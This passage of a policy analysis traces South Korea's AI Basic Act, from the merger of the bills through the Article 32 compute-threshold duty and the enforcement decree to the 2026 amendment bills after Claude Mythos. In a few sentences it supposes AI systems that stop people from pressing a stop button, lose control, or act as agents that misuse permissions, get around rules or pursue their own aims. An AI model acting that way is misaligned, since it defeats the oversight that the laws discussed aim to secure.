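| Compulsory impact assessments for high-risk AI | Lee Hoon-ki's duty to make an effort | Duty to make an effort |
| Independent regulator | None | Science ministry in charge |
| Penalties for neglecting high-risk duties | None | Fine only if a company disobeys an order |
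| Educational assessment treated as high-risk | None | School assessment included |
| Emergency stop for high-risk AI | Cho In-cheol's, for AI products generally | No such duty |
| Safety duty for powerful general-purpose AI | Jeong Jeom-sig's, for generative AI only | Duty for any AI above the compute threshold |
| Published summary of training data | Kim Woo-young's duty to report on data | No such duty |

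The groups had more success on the details than on their main demands. Less than four weeks before the committee merged the bills, they had asked for changes to the definition of affected people, the inclusion of school assessment and a wider safety duty. The merged bill moved in their direction on all three, but this doesn't prove that the groups caused the changes. Eight more bills arrived between late October and the merger, and any of the changes could have come from one of those bills, the ministry or the committee's staff.

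The demand for an emergency stop was the one most closely related to the fear of losing control of AI. Cho In-cheol, an opposition member, had proposed requiring one in AI products. The groups agreed with the idea but thought it should apply to high-risk systems. They had also cited an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death after mistaking him for a box, an accident in which a stop function might plausibly have helped. A stop button would be less useful against a system that could prevent people from pressing it, but a legal duty to build one could have given safety researchers something to develop further. The committee left the requirement out. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, notes that neither of the Act's main safety articles mentions the ability to shut a system down, although the ministry can order a company to stop providing a system.

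Oh wrote that both parties had sided with AI companies and that no legislator had fought to protect citizens. This fairly describes the final vote but not the whole process. Kwon had proposed bans and Hwang had proposed rights for users, so the groups did have sympathisers in the Assembly. But they had no one who could get these clauses through two subcommittee meetings when both parties wanted a law quickly.

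### Martial law and the final vote

The merged bill disappointed some companies too. On 3 December, Park reported in the newspaper My Daily that industry found the term "high-impact AI" vague. Companies also worried about the technical limits of watermarks and about overlapping rules for products such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The Judiciary Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December and the full Assembly on 10 December.

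President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the evening of 3 December, then withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The Judiciary Committee took up the AI bill on 17 December, eight days late.

The crisis affected at least one of the members' questions. The committee alternative exempted AI for defence or national security and left the details to a presidential decree. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, the opposition member Kim Yong-min feared that the exemption could become very broad. He asked whether it might cover tracking legislators' locations, which he said had happened during the recent "insurrection", and suggested treating military AI as high-impact AI. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that the Assembly could pass separate laws for defence if it needed them. Oh called the exemption a "toxic clause", but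 it stayed in the bill.

Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected to a different addition, the ministry's power to investigate suspected violations. He said the original bills had not contained it and that adding such material in a committee alternative was a bad way to legislate. Outsiders had little chance to comment on either addition because neither was in the bills the committee had discussed at its hearing.

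The culture ministry also tried to change the text that day. A senior official wanted companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI, as rights groups and creators also did. Yoo Sang-im replied that Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and suggested that the official had bypassed her superiors. Even she could not reopen the text so late, and an outside researcher would have had even less chance.

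Andrews reported in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* that the Assembly passed the bill on 26 December, with 260 of the 264 participating members voting for it. Oh wrote that it passed in the name of cooperation for people's livelihoods and that only civic groups criticized it. The parties had already agreed on the merged text a week before martial law, though a law both could support may have been especially useful during the political crisis.

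### The origin of the duty for large models

Article 32, the duty to manage the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computation, has clearer origins than most of the Act. Such rules use training computation as a rough proxy for danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that models trained with more computation and data tend to perform better in predictable ways, so regulators can use computation to pick out models for closer attention.

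The duty appeared in a bill led by Jeong Jeom-sig of the People Power Party. The party filed it on 17 June 2024 in a package on future industries that also included bills on biotechnology, content and digital inclusion, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill to Foster Future Industries*, whose headline names the wrong party. The party said it was acting because the whole world was paying attention to AI's possible benefits and risks.

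Lee & Ko's summary of Jeong's bill closely matches the first part of Article 32, including the threshold set by decree, but the bill covered only generative AI. An earlier bill by Ahn Cheol-soo, also of the ruling party, provided for an AI safety institute and labels on generated content but did not include this duty. The duty therefore first appeared in a bill in the new Assembly's first three weeks. That was more than three months before the hearing, so the four witnesses' testimony cannot have been the source of the duty.

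It is unclear from the sources who wrote the compute duty. It was plausibly the science ministry, since South Korean ministries sometimes give draft bills to friendly legislators to avoid the lengthy review that government bills go through. The ministry also openly sought to shape the law, announcing in August 2024 that it would put watermark rules into the AI Basic Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. But that announcement concerned a different clause, and a party adviser could equally have copied the compute duty from foreign law.

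South Korea had two foreign models to draw on, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act. Both used compute thresholds, and the ministry cited both when it explained why South Korea needed a law. The EU act is closer in content. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it requires developers above the threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It also refers to the "cumulative" computation used in training, the same measure as in Jeong's bill. The government later set its threshold at 10^26 operations (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), the same figure as in the American order.

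Seth Hays, who runs the consultancy APAC GATES, told Andrews that the Act showed no "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to adopt European rules. Hays saw it as a law about immediate local problems, above all the labelling of AI-generated content. His view is reasonable for the Act as a whole, especially since the committee rejected European-style bans, but it does not explain Article 32, which covers powerful models in general and was not a response to any particular South Korean scandal.

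The other likely influence is the Seoul AI summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, less than four weeks before the party filed Jeong's bill. Lee & Ko linked the bills' clauses on a safety institute to the AI summits. They did not link the compute duty to the summits, but its language was common in international texts by then. Under the G7's 2023 code of conduct, developers of advanced AI should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle. At Seoul, companies including Samsung Electronics and Naver made a similar promise to assess the risks of their most advanced models. It would have been awkward for the host country to ask for less in its own law, and easy to ask for this much because two of its largest technology companies had already agreed to it.

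However, Park and colleagues argued before the summit that international talks on AI had mostly produced voluntary recommendations, which put little pressure on South Korea to change its preference for promoting AI. South Korean representatives had used such talks to question strict duties aimed at poorly defined risks. The summit may therefore have supplied the subject and some of the wording, while the EU and the United States supplied the idea of applying binding rules above a compute threshold. This is the most likely explanation, but it rests on dates and similar wording, and no official has confirmed it.

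There is no sign that anyone lobbied for the duty before it appeared. Lee & Ko, the ministry and the rights groups all discussed the legislation, but none named an expert or organisation behind it. Outside safety researchers may still have influenced it indirectly. Researchers abroad had studied compute thresholds as a way to govern the most capable models, and South Korean legislators could have drawn on that work without meeting any of them.

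The rights groups took an interest in the duty once it existed, and in October they wrote that legislators should extend it from generative AI to general-purpose AI, because companies would also use the same powerful models to make predictions and decisions. They pointed out that Kim Woo-young's bill already covered general-purpose models. That bill would have required companies with high-risk models to report their safety evaluation results and cybersecurity measures to the government.

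In the merger, the committee dropped the restriction to generative AI and required companies to report the results of their risk management to the ministry. The new power of investigation to which Park Jun-tae objected also covers Article 32. These changes made the duty broader and somewhat easier to enforce than in the version Lee & Ko described in October. The first two changes are at least as likely to have come from Kim's bill as from the groups' opinion, which praised parts of that bill. Nobody at the hearing had publicly asked for any of the three changes out of concern about catastrophic risk.

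Article 32 could apply to several South Korean developers if the threshold were low, but might apply to no model if it were high. Legislators left the threshold to the government, which had a little over a year to write the decree.

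## South Korea's enforcement decree and the compute threshold

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies only to very large models, and officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT set the size threshold in the enforcement decree. They also wrote notices and guidelines on how to comply. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the decree turns the Act's duties into working rules, the notices cover what to document and when to file it, and the guidelines offer non-binding checklists and examples. An outside expert who had missed the parliamentary debate could still try to change any of these texts.

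### Drafting and consultation

The first outside experts to organise were worried about vague wording. On 25 February 2025 the Korean AI Law Society set up a committee of 65 experts on amending the Act, with law professor Choi Kyoungjin chairing its general subcommittee. Asia Business Daily reported an agenda for the five subcommittees that included special provisions to support innovation but did not mention dangerous models.

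Only the Assembly could amend the Act, but the committee's work was also relevant to the decree. A senior ministry official told the newspaper that the government had chosen to pass the law quickly and supplement it later through amendments or enforcement decrees. The official mentioned the society's attempt to define "high-impact AI" and promised to listen to industry and civic groups as well. The ministry was therefore paying attention to Choi's group while its own team drafted the decree. It is unclear who was on that team or what it took from the society's work.

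The team had hoped to settle its draft in March 2025. The ministry then planned to publish drafts by the end of June but missed that deadline, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee's (2026) overview for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. The draft that the ministry presented to the new Strategy Committee on 8 September already contained the threshold of 10^26 operations, which stayed the same in every later version. Anyone who influenced the threshold probably did so before the public saw the text.

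On 17 September the ministry released two draft notices and five draft guidelines and asked for opinions on the whole package. The formal consultation on the decree ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December 2025. This was eight times as long as the Japanese consultation of June 2026, and people had already had two months to read and criticise a draft. The ministry also took comments online until 21 January 2026, but it promulgated the decree that same day, so the last comments could have affected only the notices and guidelines.

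The long consultation seems to have changed little. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT would finalise the decree largely as drafted. By then the minister was Bae Kyung-hoon, who had asked the Assembly for minimal standards when he ran LG AI Research. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that officials had focused on promotion and kept requirements to the necessary minimum.

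The clearest concession went to other government regulators. The ministry wrote that it had consulted those responsible for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and personal data, among others. A company that fulfils similar duties under their laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, now counts as complying with the AI Basic Act. Officials linked this rule to the other regulators' input, which is stronger evidence of influence than most outsiders have.

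The outcome matches at least one request from technology companies. In October 2025 CCIA (2025), an American trade association, asked the ministry to apply the transparency rules to companies that deploy AI and not to those that develop it. Under the final guidance, only the company that provides a product to users has to label it. But the ministry may have read the Act that way from the start. BSA, the software companies' association, sent comments in October and again on the last day of the consultation. Its second comments also addressed duties that the ministry had newly introduced, so the draft had not moved only in industry's direction. It is unclear whether any researcher on catastrophic risk commented on the threshold.

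### Which models the duty covers

The Act refers to the cumulative number of floating-point operations used to train a model, which are the additions and multiplications a computer performs on decimal numbers. A slow computer running for a year can therefore reach the threshold just as a fast one can in a month. Some English accounts, including Helen Lee's, mistakenly give the threshold in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

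A large total is not enough by itself. According to the lawyer Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a model falls under the safety duty only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it.
- It represents the state of the art.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights.

DLA Piper describes the same combination. Baker Botts had described the drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. On that reading, the ministry could have applied the rule to a dangerous model trained with less computation. But in its November summary, the ministry already treated risk as an additional test for models above the threshold, so the two firms may have read the same rule differently.

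Officials justified the threshold by citing the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in a Californian law on frontier AI. The ministry chose the higher of the two, which covers fewer models. Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* traces the Korean figure to an American national security memorandum.

The state-of-the-art condition spares the ministry from supervising a growing number of outdated models, but it could also exempt models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may no longer be state of the art. Whether it would then be exempt depends on how the ministry applies the condition.

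### A worked example

Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and the active ones are those it uses to process any one token. The six comes from roughly two operations per active parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how that parameter should change.

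For a model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25. The table shows how the estimate changes with model size and the amount of training text.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | 90% |
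| 1 trillion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |

The model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls just short of the Korean threshold. The model trained on 20 trillion exceeds it, and the safety duty applies if that model also meets the other two conditions. All four models in the table would exceed the European threshold, including the one with 100 billion parameters.

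The models trained on 15 and 20 trillion tokens would probably be about equally dangerous, which is a weakness of any fixed threshold. A developer could also avoid the duty by stopping at 16 trillion tokens. That might not work for long, because developers usually keep training a model after it has learned from text, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Another 10^25 operations of such training would bring the total for the 15-trillion-token model to 10^26. The word "cumulative" suggests that those operations count. Computation used later to answer questions is not training, so it would not count.

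### No known model above the line

In September 2025 the ministry believed that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, though it expected some to do so soon. When the Act took effect four months later, the government still believed that no existing model met it, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). As of late 2026, neither the ministry nor any developer appears to have publicly named a model that does.

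Outsiders can't easily check the government's view. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and the reported statement does not show which of the three conditions the leading models failed to meet. The view may also be out of date, because companies have released more capable models since January.

Officials described the safety duty for frontier AI as a world first. This can be true only of national laws, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

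### What a developer has to do

If a model does qualify, the duty falls on the company that trained it. Eichen's account of the decree and guidelines gives the fullest description of what that company must do:

1. It looks for risks throughout the model's life, including systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests, and documents and updates its findings every quarter.
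2. It assesses how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. People from several disciplines do this work, and they must be independent of the teams for development, business and marketing.
3. It decides which risks to reduce first and how. Greater risks need approval under stricter requirements. It then repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked.
4. It sets up a system to watch for safety incidents and for early signs of them, with a dedicated team and trained staff.
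5. It sends the ministry documents on all this within three months of determining that the model qualifies, and again within one month if it discovers new risks or a modification makes the model riskier.

A developer must tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must submit a first report on its response within seven days, and a report on how it resolved the problem within 15 days.

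The examples of safety incidents include harmful output, leaks of personal data, and major malfunctions or loss of control. This is more than the Japanese government has written into any rule for companies. But "loss of control" appears beside malfunctions, so officials may have been thinking more of a runaway machine than of a model that resists correction. It is unclear who suggested the phrase.

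Eichen describes this guidance as interpretive and likely to change. The notice on how to carry out the safety duty ranks above the guidelines, but it was still a draft seven months after the Act took effect. In August 2026, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the government had finished revising the Act.

A company that builds on someone else's model can also take on the duty if it changes the model substantially. Substantial changes include altering at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the model's risks, and combining the model with a high-impact AI system. No model is known to qualify, so the rule has not mattered yet. Once one does, a start-up that builds it into a hiring tool may need to check whether the duty applies to it.

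### Who checks the developer

The developer does most of the checking itself. The people who assess the risks must be independent of its commercial teams, but they can be its employees. Under the guidelines, the developer should have a response team that can call on outside expertise when needed, so safety researchers may have a role, but only if the developer invites them.

The ministry receives the documents and can investigate a possible breach. Eichen describes no requirement for the ministry to approve a model before release, or for an outside body to test it. A developer has three months to file its documents, so it could release the model before any official has read them.

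ITIF summarises Korea AISI's job under the Act as analysing risks, developing standards and methods for evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. The institute could help the ministry understand a developer's documents, but that is different from having a right to test the model.

The decree at least gives the ministry a contact for foreign developers. A company without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if its yearly revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or it has at least a million daily users in the country. The ministry's draft also covered companies from which it had requested material after an incident. According to Asia Economy, the rule would apply to OpenAI and Google. This requirement may be the part of the decree that matters most for frontier models in practice, because the ministry can fine companies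 that break it without first issuing an order.

### Too empty or too heavy

The rights groups that called the regulation virtually non-existent were mainly criticizing its treatment of high-impact AI. The Act let the government add fields to the high-impact list by decree, but officials added none. Sangeun Lee reported that surveillance systems would generally fall outside the category unless they directly threatened life or physical safety. Hyundai Steel, for example, had caused an outcry by using robot patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers.

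The groups also objected to how the decree treated organisations that use AI to make decisions about other people. A hospital that diagnoses patients with AI, an employer that screens applicants and a bank that assesses loans all counted as "users", so they did not have to explain their use of AI to the people affected. The state's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes. Min, a company privacy lawyer, made a similar complaint in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

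The charge of emptiness applies even more strongly to Article 32, because its duty covers no known model and so has no effect yet. A defender of the decree could answer that the rules are meant for the first model that qualifies, and that they are easier to write early than during a crisis. The ministry expected qualifying models soon.

Companies complained of cost and confusion. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, which Helen Lee cites, 98% of 101 South Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The survey shows that the ministry had left small firms little time, since the final decree came out only a day before the Act took effect, but not that the duties were too heavy. It is also weak evidence about the safety duty, because few start-ups could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Their problems were labelling, documentation and the definition of high-impact AI.

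ITIF argued that computation does not reliably predict risk and that the Assembly should remove the compute threshold from Article 32. Under its proposal, Korea AISI would instead test AI systems already in use in high-impact fields, monitor failures and publish its findings. This is stricter than the current rules in one way, because a public body would test the systems, whereas developers are now the main judges of their own work. But tests after release work best for faults that show up gradually, such as a medical system misreading some patients' scans, and come too late if a model has already helped someone build a weapon.

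Some researchers who support compute thresholds also see problems with them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, for example, examines how developers can make a model more capable without a matching rise in its counted training computation. They can fine-tune or reuse an existing model, or let a model use more computation when it answers. Supporters usually argue that computation is easy to measure and known before release, so it can serve as a first filter.

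The Korean decree uses the compute threshold as a filter. Because a model must meet all three conditions, those added to the threshold can exempt a large model that turns out to be harmless or outdated, but they cannot bring in a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. A researcher worried about catastrophic risk would want a way to bring in such models too, and this was presumably the attraction of the power to designate models that Baker Botts saw in the drafts.

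### The pause on investigations and fines

From the start, the ministry planned a pause on fines. The September draft already mentioned a guidance period, and Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the period was meant to limit market confusion. ITIF also recommended such a period, but its report came out after the draft, so it cannot have been the source of the idea. Helen Lee attributes the decision to companies' requests for more time and to delays in Europe. At least one legislator had wanted to postpone the Act's obligations until January 2029.

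Officials promised more leniency as the Act's start date approached. In September 2025 they said that they would impose no fines for at least a year but could still investigate and issue corrective orders. By January 2026, according to Jie, they were also promising no investigations or administrative sanctions, and said they might extend the period depending on international standards and the market. According to other reports from that month, investigations were still possible in exceptional cases, and Eichen notes that the ministry kept its legal power to issue orders.

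A fine under Article 32 comes only after an investigation and a disobeyed order, so a pause on fines alone would have left the earlier steps in enforcing the safety duty in place. Pausing investigations stops the process at the beginning, except where something has already gone badly wrong.

The government has suspended the sanctions but not the obligations, as Lee Keun-woo (2026) stressed in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer's column for company managers. A careful company may well comply anyway, if only because its customers or a court could later ask what it did. The end of the pause would change little for a large developer, since the maximum fine is 30 million won. Helen Lee recommends that the government start enforcing the Act in stages, with higher penalties, instead of extending the pause beyond January 2027.

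### Confusion over scope in 2026

Companies' questions in the first year were mostly about everyday products. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (ETNews, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI. Any questions about Article 32 were among the remaining 132.

Many of the transparency questions arose from the rules for invisible watermarks. A company may mark AI-generated content in a way that only machines can read, but must then also tell people at least once, in words or speech, that AI made it. Some companies saw little point in using an invisible mark if they also had to tell people. A lawyer told ETNews that it would be more efficient to make model developers responsible for invisible marks, since they have the technology. A bill before the Assembly would divide responsibility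 in a similar way. A year earlier, CCIA had asked for developers to be left out.

Under the guidelines, a company decides whether its system is high-impact AI by first checking whether the system operates in a listed field and then judging how serious its effects could be. Meaningful human review often keeps a system out of the category. Lee Keun-woo gave the example of recruitment, where software that corrects spelling in a CV differs from software that ranks applicants. If a manager simply copies the ranking, the manager's signature on the decision is unlikely to keep the software out of the category.

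In January the government had said that no service in South Korea counted as high-impact, with fully automated systems such as future self-driving cars in mind. This reassured industry but was hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a system can qualify when people rely heavily on its output. When a company asks the ministry to confirm a system's status, officials consult an expert panel and normally answer within 30 days, though they can extend this once by another 30 days. The panel gives outside experts a role in applying the law, but its advice does not bind the government or the courts.

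Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that people can reasonably disagree about what "significant impact" means. Seon wanted the Act or a binding decree, rather than a ministry notice, to define the term so that companies could predict how the law would apply to them. The 65 experts had set out to solve much the same problem 19 months earlier.

In November 2026, it was still unclear who had duties under the Act. At a seminar in Seoul on the 16th, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee described a bank that develops its own AI to assess loans. Because the bank provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally, it could argue that it does not "provide" AI and is therefore neither a developer nor an operator under the Act. On that reading, it would not have to tell applicants that AI was judging them, and applicants who did not know this would find it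 hard to challenge the result.

ZDNet Korea (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, reported that Kang did not consider such systems exempt and wanted the government to rule out that interpretation. Rights groups had criticised the treatment of banks and employers a year earlier, during the consultation on the decree. A lawyer from a large commercial firm now pointed to much the same gap, which suggests that the groups had found a real defect. Kang also asked whether the rules for loans and hiring cover insurance premiums, automated investment and other personnel decisions. Some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for systems that could harm consumers but were not clearly high-impact.

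Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises legislators, focused on AI agents. An agent can take many steps in a short time, so it may be hard to find out which step caused an accident and whether the model's developer or the company running it was at fault. Jeong wanted records that would let investigators reconstruct events, and a clear division between actions that need a person's approval and those an agent may take alone. He also thought the Act did too little to compensate victims.

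The government had already amended the decree once by then, in July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports changes concerning public procurement, support for start-ups and help for people with poor access to AI, but none to the compute threshold. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) reports that members of the Assembly filed nine bills to amend the Act in the six weeks to early August, including one on dangerous models. Jeong urged legislators to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before adopting it.

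## South Korea's 2026 debate on frontier AI

The AI Basic Act's safety duty for very large models covered no known model when the Act took effect. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was finding software flaws that people had missed for decades, and South Korean politicians began asking whether the Act was enough. Legislators proposed amendments over the summer of 2026. In the autumn, the Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, held a public seminar on whether to slow AI development. The speakers included an outside AI safety researcher.

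### The president's committee

The Strategy Committee replaced the National AI Committee under a presidential decree of 4 September 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim said at the time that the old committee had mainly given advice. The new one also sets long-term strategy, settles disputes between ministries and checks whether they have done what they promised. It can have up to 50 members, five more than before, and has three vice-chairs instead of one. The vice-chair from the private sector now works full time. The decree gave seats to more ministers, including those for defence, health and labour.

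These powers make a seat on the committee more valuable to an outsider than a seat on Japan's expert panel, which only advises. However, none of the changes that Shin & Kim list reserves a seat for someone who works on AI safety. It is unclear how many of the private-sector members work in that field, and even an exact count would show only their access to the committee, not their influence on it.

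Eight subcommittees and six task forces held most of the roughly 100 meetings behind the committee's action plan. The committee also held an overnight debate, finished a draft in November 2025, briefed 330 organisations on 30 December and took public comments. Outsiders who missed the early meetings therefore had a later chance to object, which Japan's study group did not offer between its last hearing and its draft.

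The committee then lost its leaders for part of 2026. Ha Jung-woo, the president's senior secretary for AI, resigned in April to run for parliament in Busan, and the full-time vice-chair also left. Both posts were still empty in early August, when *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026) reported growing worry in industry and universities. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, ran the committee as co-vice-chair in the meantime. Ha returned as full-time vice-chair on 31 August. Under the new arrangement, the president's office coordinates the ministries, the committee handles long-term strategy and the science ministry carries out policy, according to *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다* (장, 2026).

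### Severe risk in the action plan

The South Korean government published the action plan in February 2026, before the change of leaders. It contains 326 recommendations, grouped into 99 tasks. The science ministry is responsible for 121 of the recommendations and the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency, for ten.

One recommendation is for the spy agency to work with the disease control agency, the nuclear safety commission and several ministries to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could cause. A note gives the example of someone using AI to make a dangerous virus. Japan's study group had only asked the ministries concerned to consider what more they needed to do. The Korean plan is firmer because it names an agency to lead the work, but it sets no deadline for this recommendation. It does give the spy agency until the middle of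 2027 to set up red-teaming of AI in the public sector, with help from private security firms and ethical hackers.

The last of the 99 tasks is about AI safety. By the end of 2026, the science ministry and Korea AISI are to write a plan for making advanced AI safe and evaluating it throughout its life. Korea AISI is also to work with its American, British and Japanese counterparts and lead the development of a safety framework compatible with foreign rules. The dangers the task mentions are fake news, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The task comes under international cooperation rather than regulation, and the committee justifies it partly by arguing that a country that wins in safety technology also wins the competition for global trust. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk might not share this motive, but they would probably still want the evaluations.

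The committee also wanted South Korea to build the kind of AI that worries such researchers most. Task 13 calls for a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026, to develop AGI and other technology that could change the balance of power in AI. It compares American efforts to the Manhattan Project. The task covers elite researchers, funding and the institute's independence, but not how people would keep control of what the institute built.

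The committee was more cautious about AI agents. It warned that because agents make and carry out decisions themselves, an error or malicious manipulation could cause large-scale damage. The science ministry and the privacy commission have until the end of 2026 to plan for agents that malfunction, misuse their permissions or get around rules. A note suggests logging what agents do, blocking unauthorised actions and making later audits possible. These measures were meant mainly for security, but they would also be useful against an agent that pursued aims of its own.

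The committee mostly wanted the AI Basic Act to impose lighter duties. It first considered postponing the Act, then settled for changes after the start date because of practical limits such as the need to consult the Assembly. It asked the ministry to simplify paperwork and ease the duties of companies that use other companies' models. It also wanted the rules to state that general-purpose models are not high-impact AI. If the ministry does this, Article 32 will be the main safety rule for such models.

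The committee wanted to amend the Act to protect everyone affected by an AI system instead of only its "users", as rights groups had demanded in October 2024. Others, including the state's human rights commission, had criticised the same gap, so the groups may not deserve all the credit. Still, their argument had reached a committee that was otherwise trying to reduce the burden on companies. None of the amendments the committee listed would change the compute threshold.

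### The response to Claude Mythos

Mythos caused alarm in South Korea because it found a software flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If an AI can do this cheaply, attackers may find flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids faster than their owners can fix them. An ETNews column noted that Mythos and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both advanced the field while South Korea's AI leadership was incomplete.

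On the day he took office as vice-chair, Ha told reporters that AI's direct link to national security had become more important since Mythos. The news site iNews24 reported that the committee had been following the subject through a special committee on security, and was also promoting a scheme for continuously reporting and fixing software flaws, with AI helping to find them.

The government had planned this scheme before Mythos made it more urgent. In the February action plan, the committee gave itself until March to write a roadmap, with a pilot by the end of 2026 and changes to the law in 2027. People who find a flaw would tell the maker first and wait for a repair, as in the procedure that the Japanese research institute NICT proposed for AI models. If the maker did nothing for a reasonable period, such as 90 days, the finders could publish limited details. The plan also calls for guidelines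 to protect people who look for flaws in good faith.

*하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"* (안, 2026) reports that Ha's inaugural speech that day set three directions for the committee: making South Korea one of the top three AI powers, spreading AI through industry and public services, and sharing the benefits with everyone. Security was not the main theme of this speech either. Ha also wanted South Korea to become a country that the world's AI supply chain cannot replace, an aim the committee repeated at its first anniversary a week later, according to *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026).

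### Nine bills in six weeks

Members of the National Assembly acted earlier, filing nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 describes the contents of eight, six of which are in the table.

| Lead sponsor | Party | Filed | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | 25 June | Companies set limits on AI agents in advance |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | 26 June | Developers may train AI on data that is not personal |
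| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | 8 July | No label for simple AI editing, such as colour correction |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | 21 July | Security reviews and access controls for AI in public bodies |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | 26 July | Developers add machine-readable marks, and service providers add visible labels |
| Kim Sung-won | People Power Party | 3 August | The state designates and manages high-risk models |

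Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party proposed treating AI as high-impact if it assigns work to employees or manages them. Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the government must protect from AI's harms.

Kim Woo-young and Ahn had included safety measures in their 2024 bills, but in the summer of 2026 they turned to labels, which companies often asked the ministry about. Of the eight bills, only Kim Sung-won's is about dangerous models themselves.

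### Kim Sung-won's bill on high-risk models

Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues argued that high-performance models had made new threats to national security and public safety real. They said the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI and too little on managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats. Their bill would let the state designate and manage models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its stated purpose is to protect the public and critical infrastructure from cyber threats.

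The sponsors' account of the law is incomplete, because Article 32 already contains a safety duty for very large models. But their complaint is fair in practice, since that duty applies to no known model. Mythos is the most likely reason for the bill, given the bill's timing and focus on cyberattacks, but 안's summary of the sponsors' reasons doesn't name it.

Article 32 would not apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the compute threshold, even if the model were excellent at breaking into computer networks. Kim Sung-won's bill would close this gap by letting officials designate a model because of what it can do.

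Designation would require officials to know what a model can do, which developers usually learn first. Officials who waited for an attack would act too late to prevent it, but if they acted on suspicion, a company could reasonably ask what evidence they had and how to get off the list. Designation would also achieve little after a developer published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone could already have a copy. A good version of the bill would therefore need people who can test models independently and a power to see them before release.

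The bill also has limited political support so far. Kim Sung-won belongs to the People Power Party, which has been in opposition since the 2025 presidential election, and the bill had ten sponsors, the minimum for a member's bill. Opposition bills can still influence the law. The compute duty in Article 32 began in a bill from one party, and the Assembly's committee broadened the duty when it merged the bills. Kim Sung-won's idea could likewise become a clause in another bill.

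### Kim Hyun's bill on AI agents

Kim Hyun and 11 colleagues proposed requiring companies to decide in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do. A travel company, for example, might let its agent search for flights and hold a seat but require the customer's approval before the agent pays. Companies would also have to manage the risk of security breaches and malfunctions when they connect agents to outside systems.

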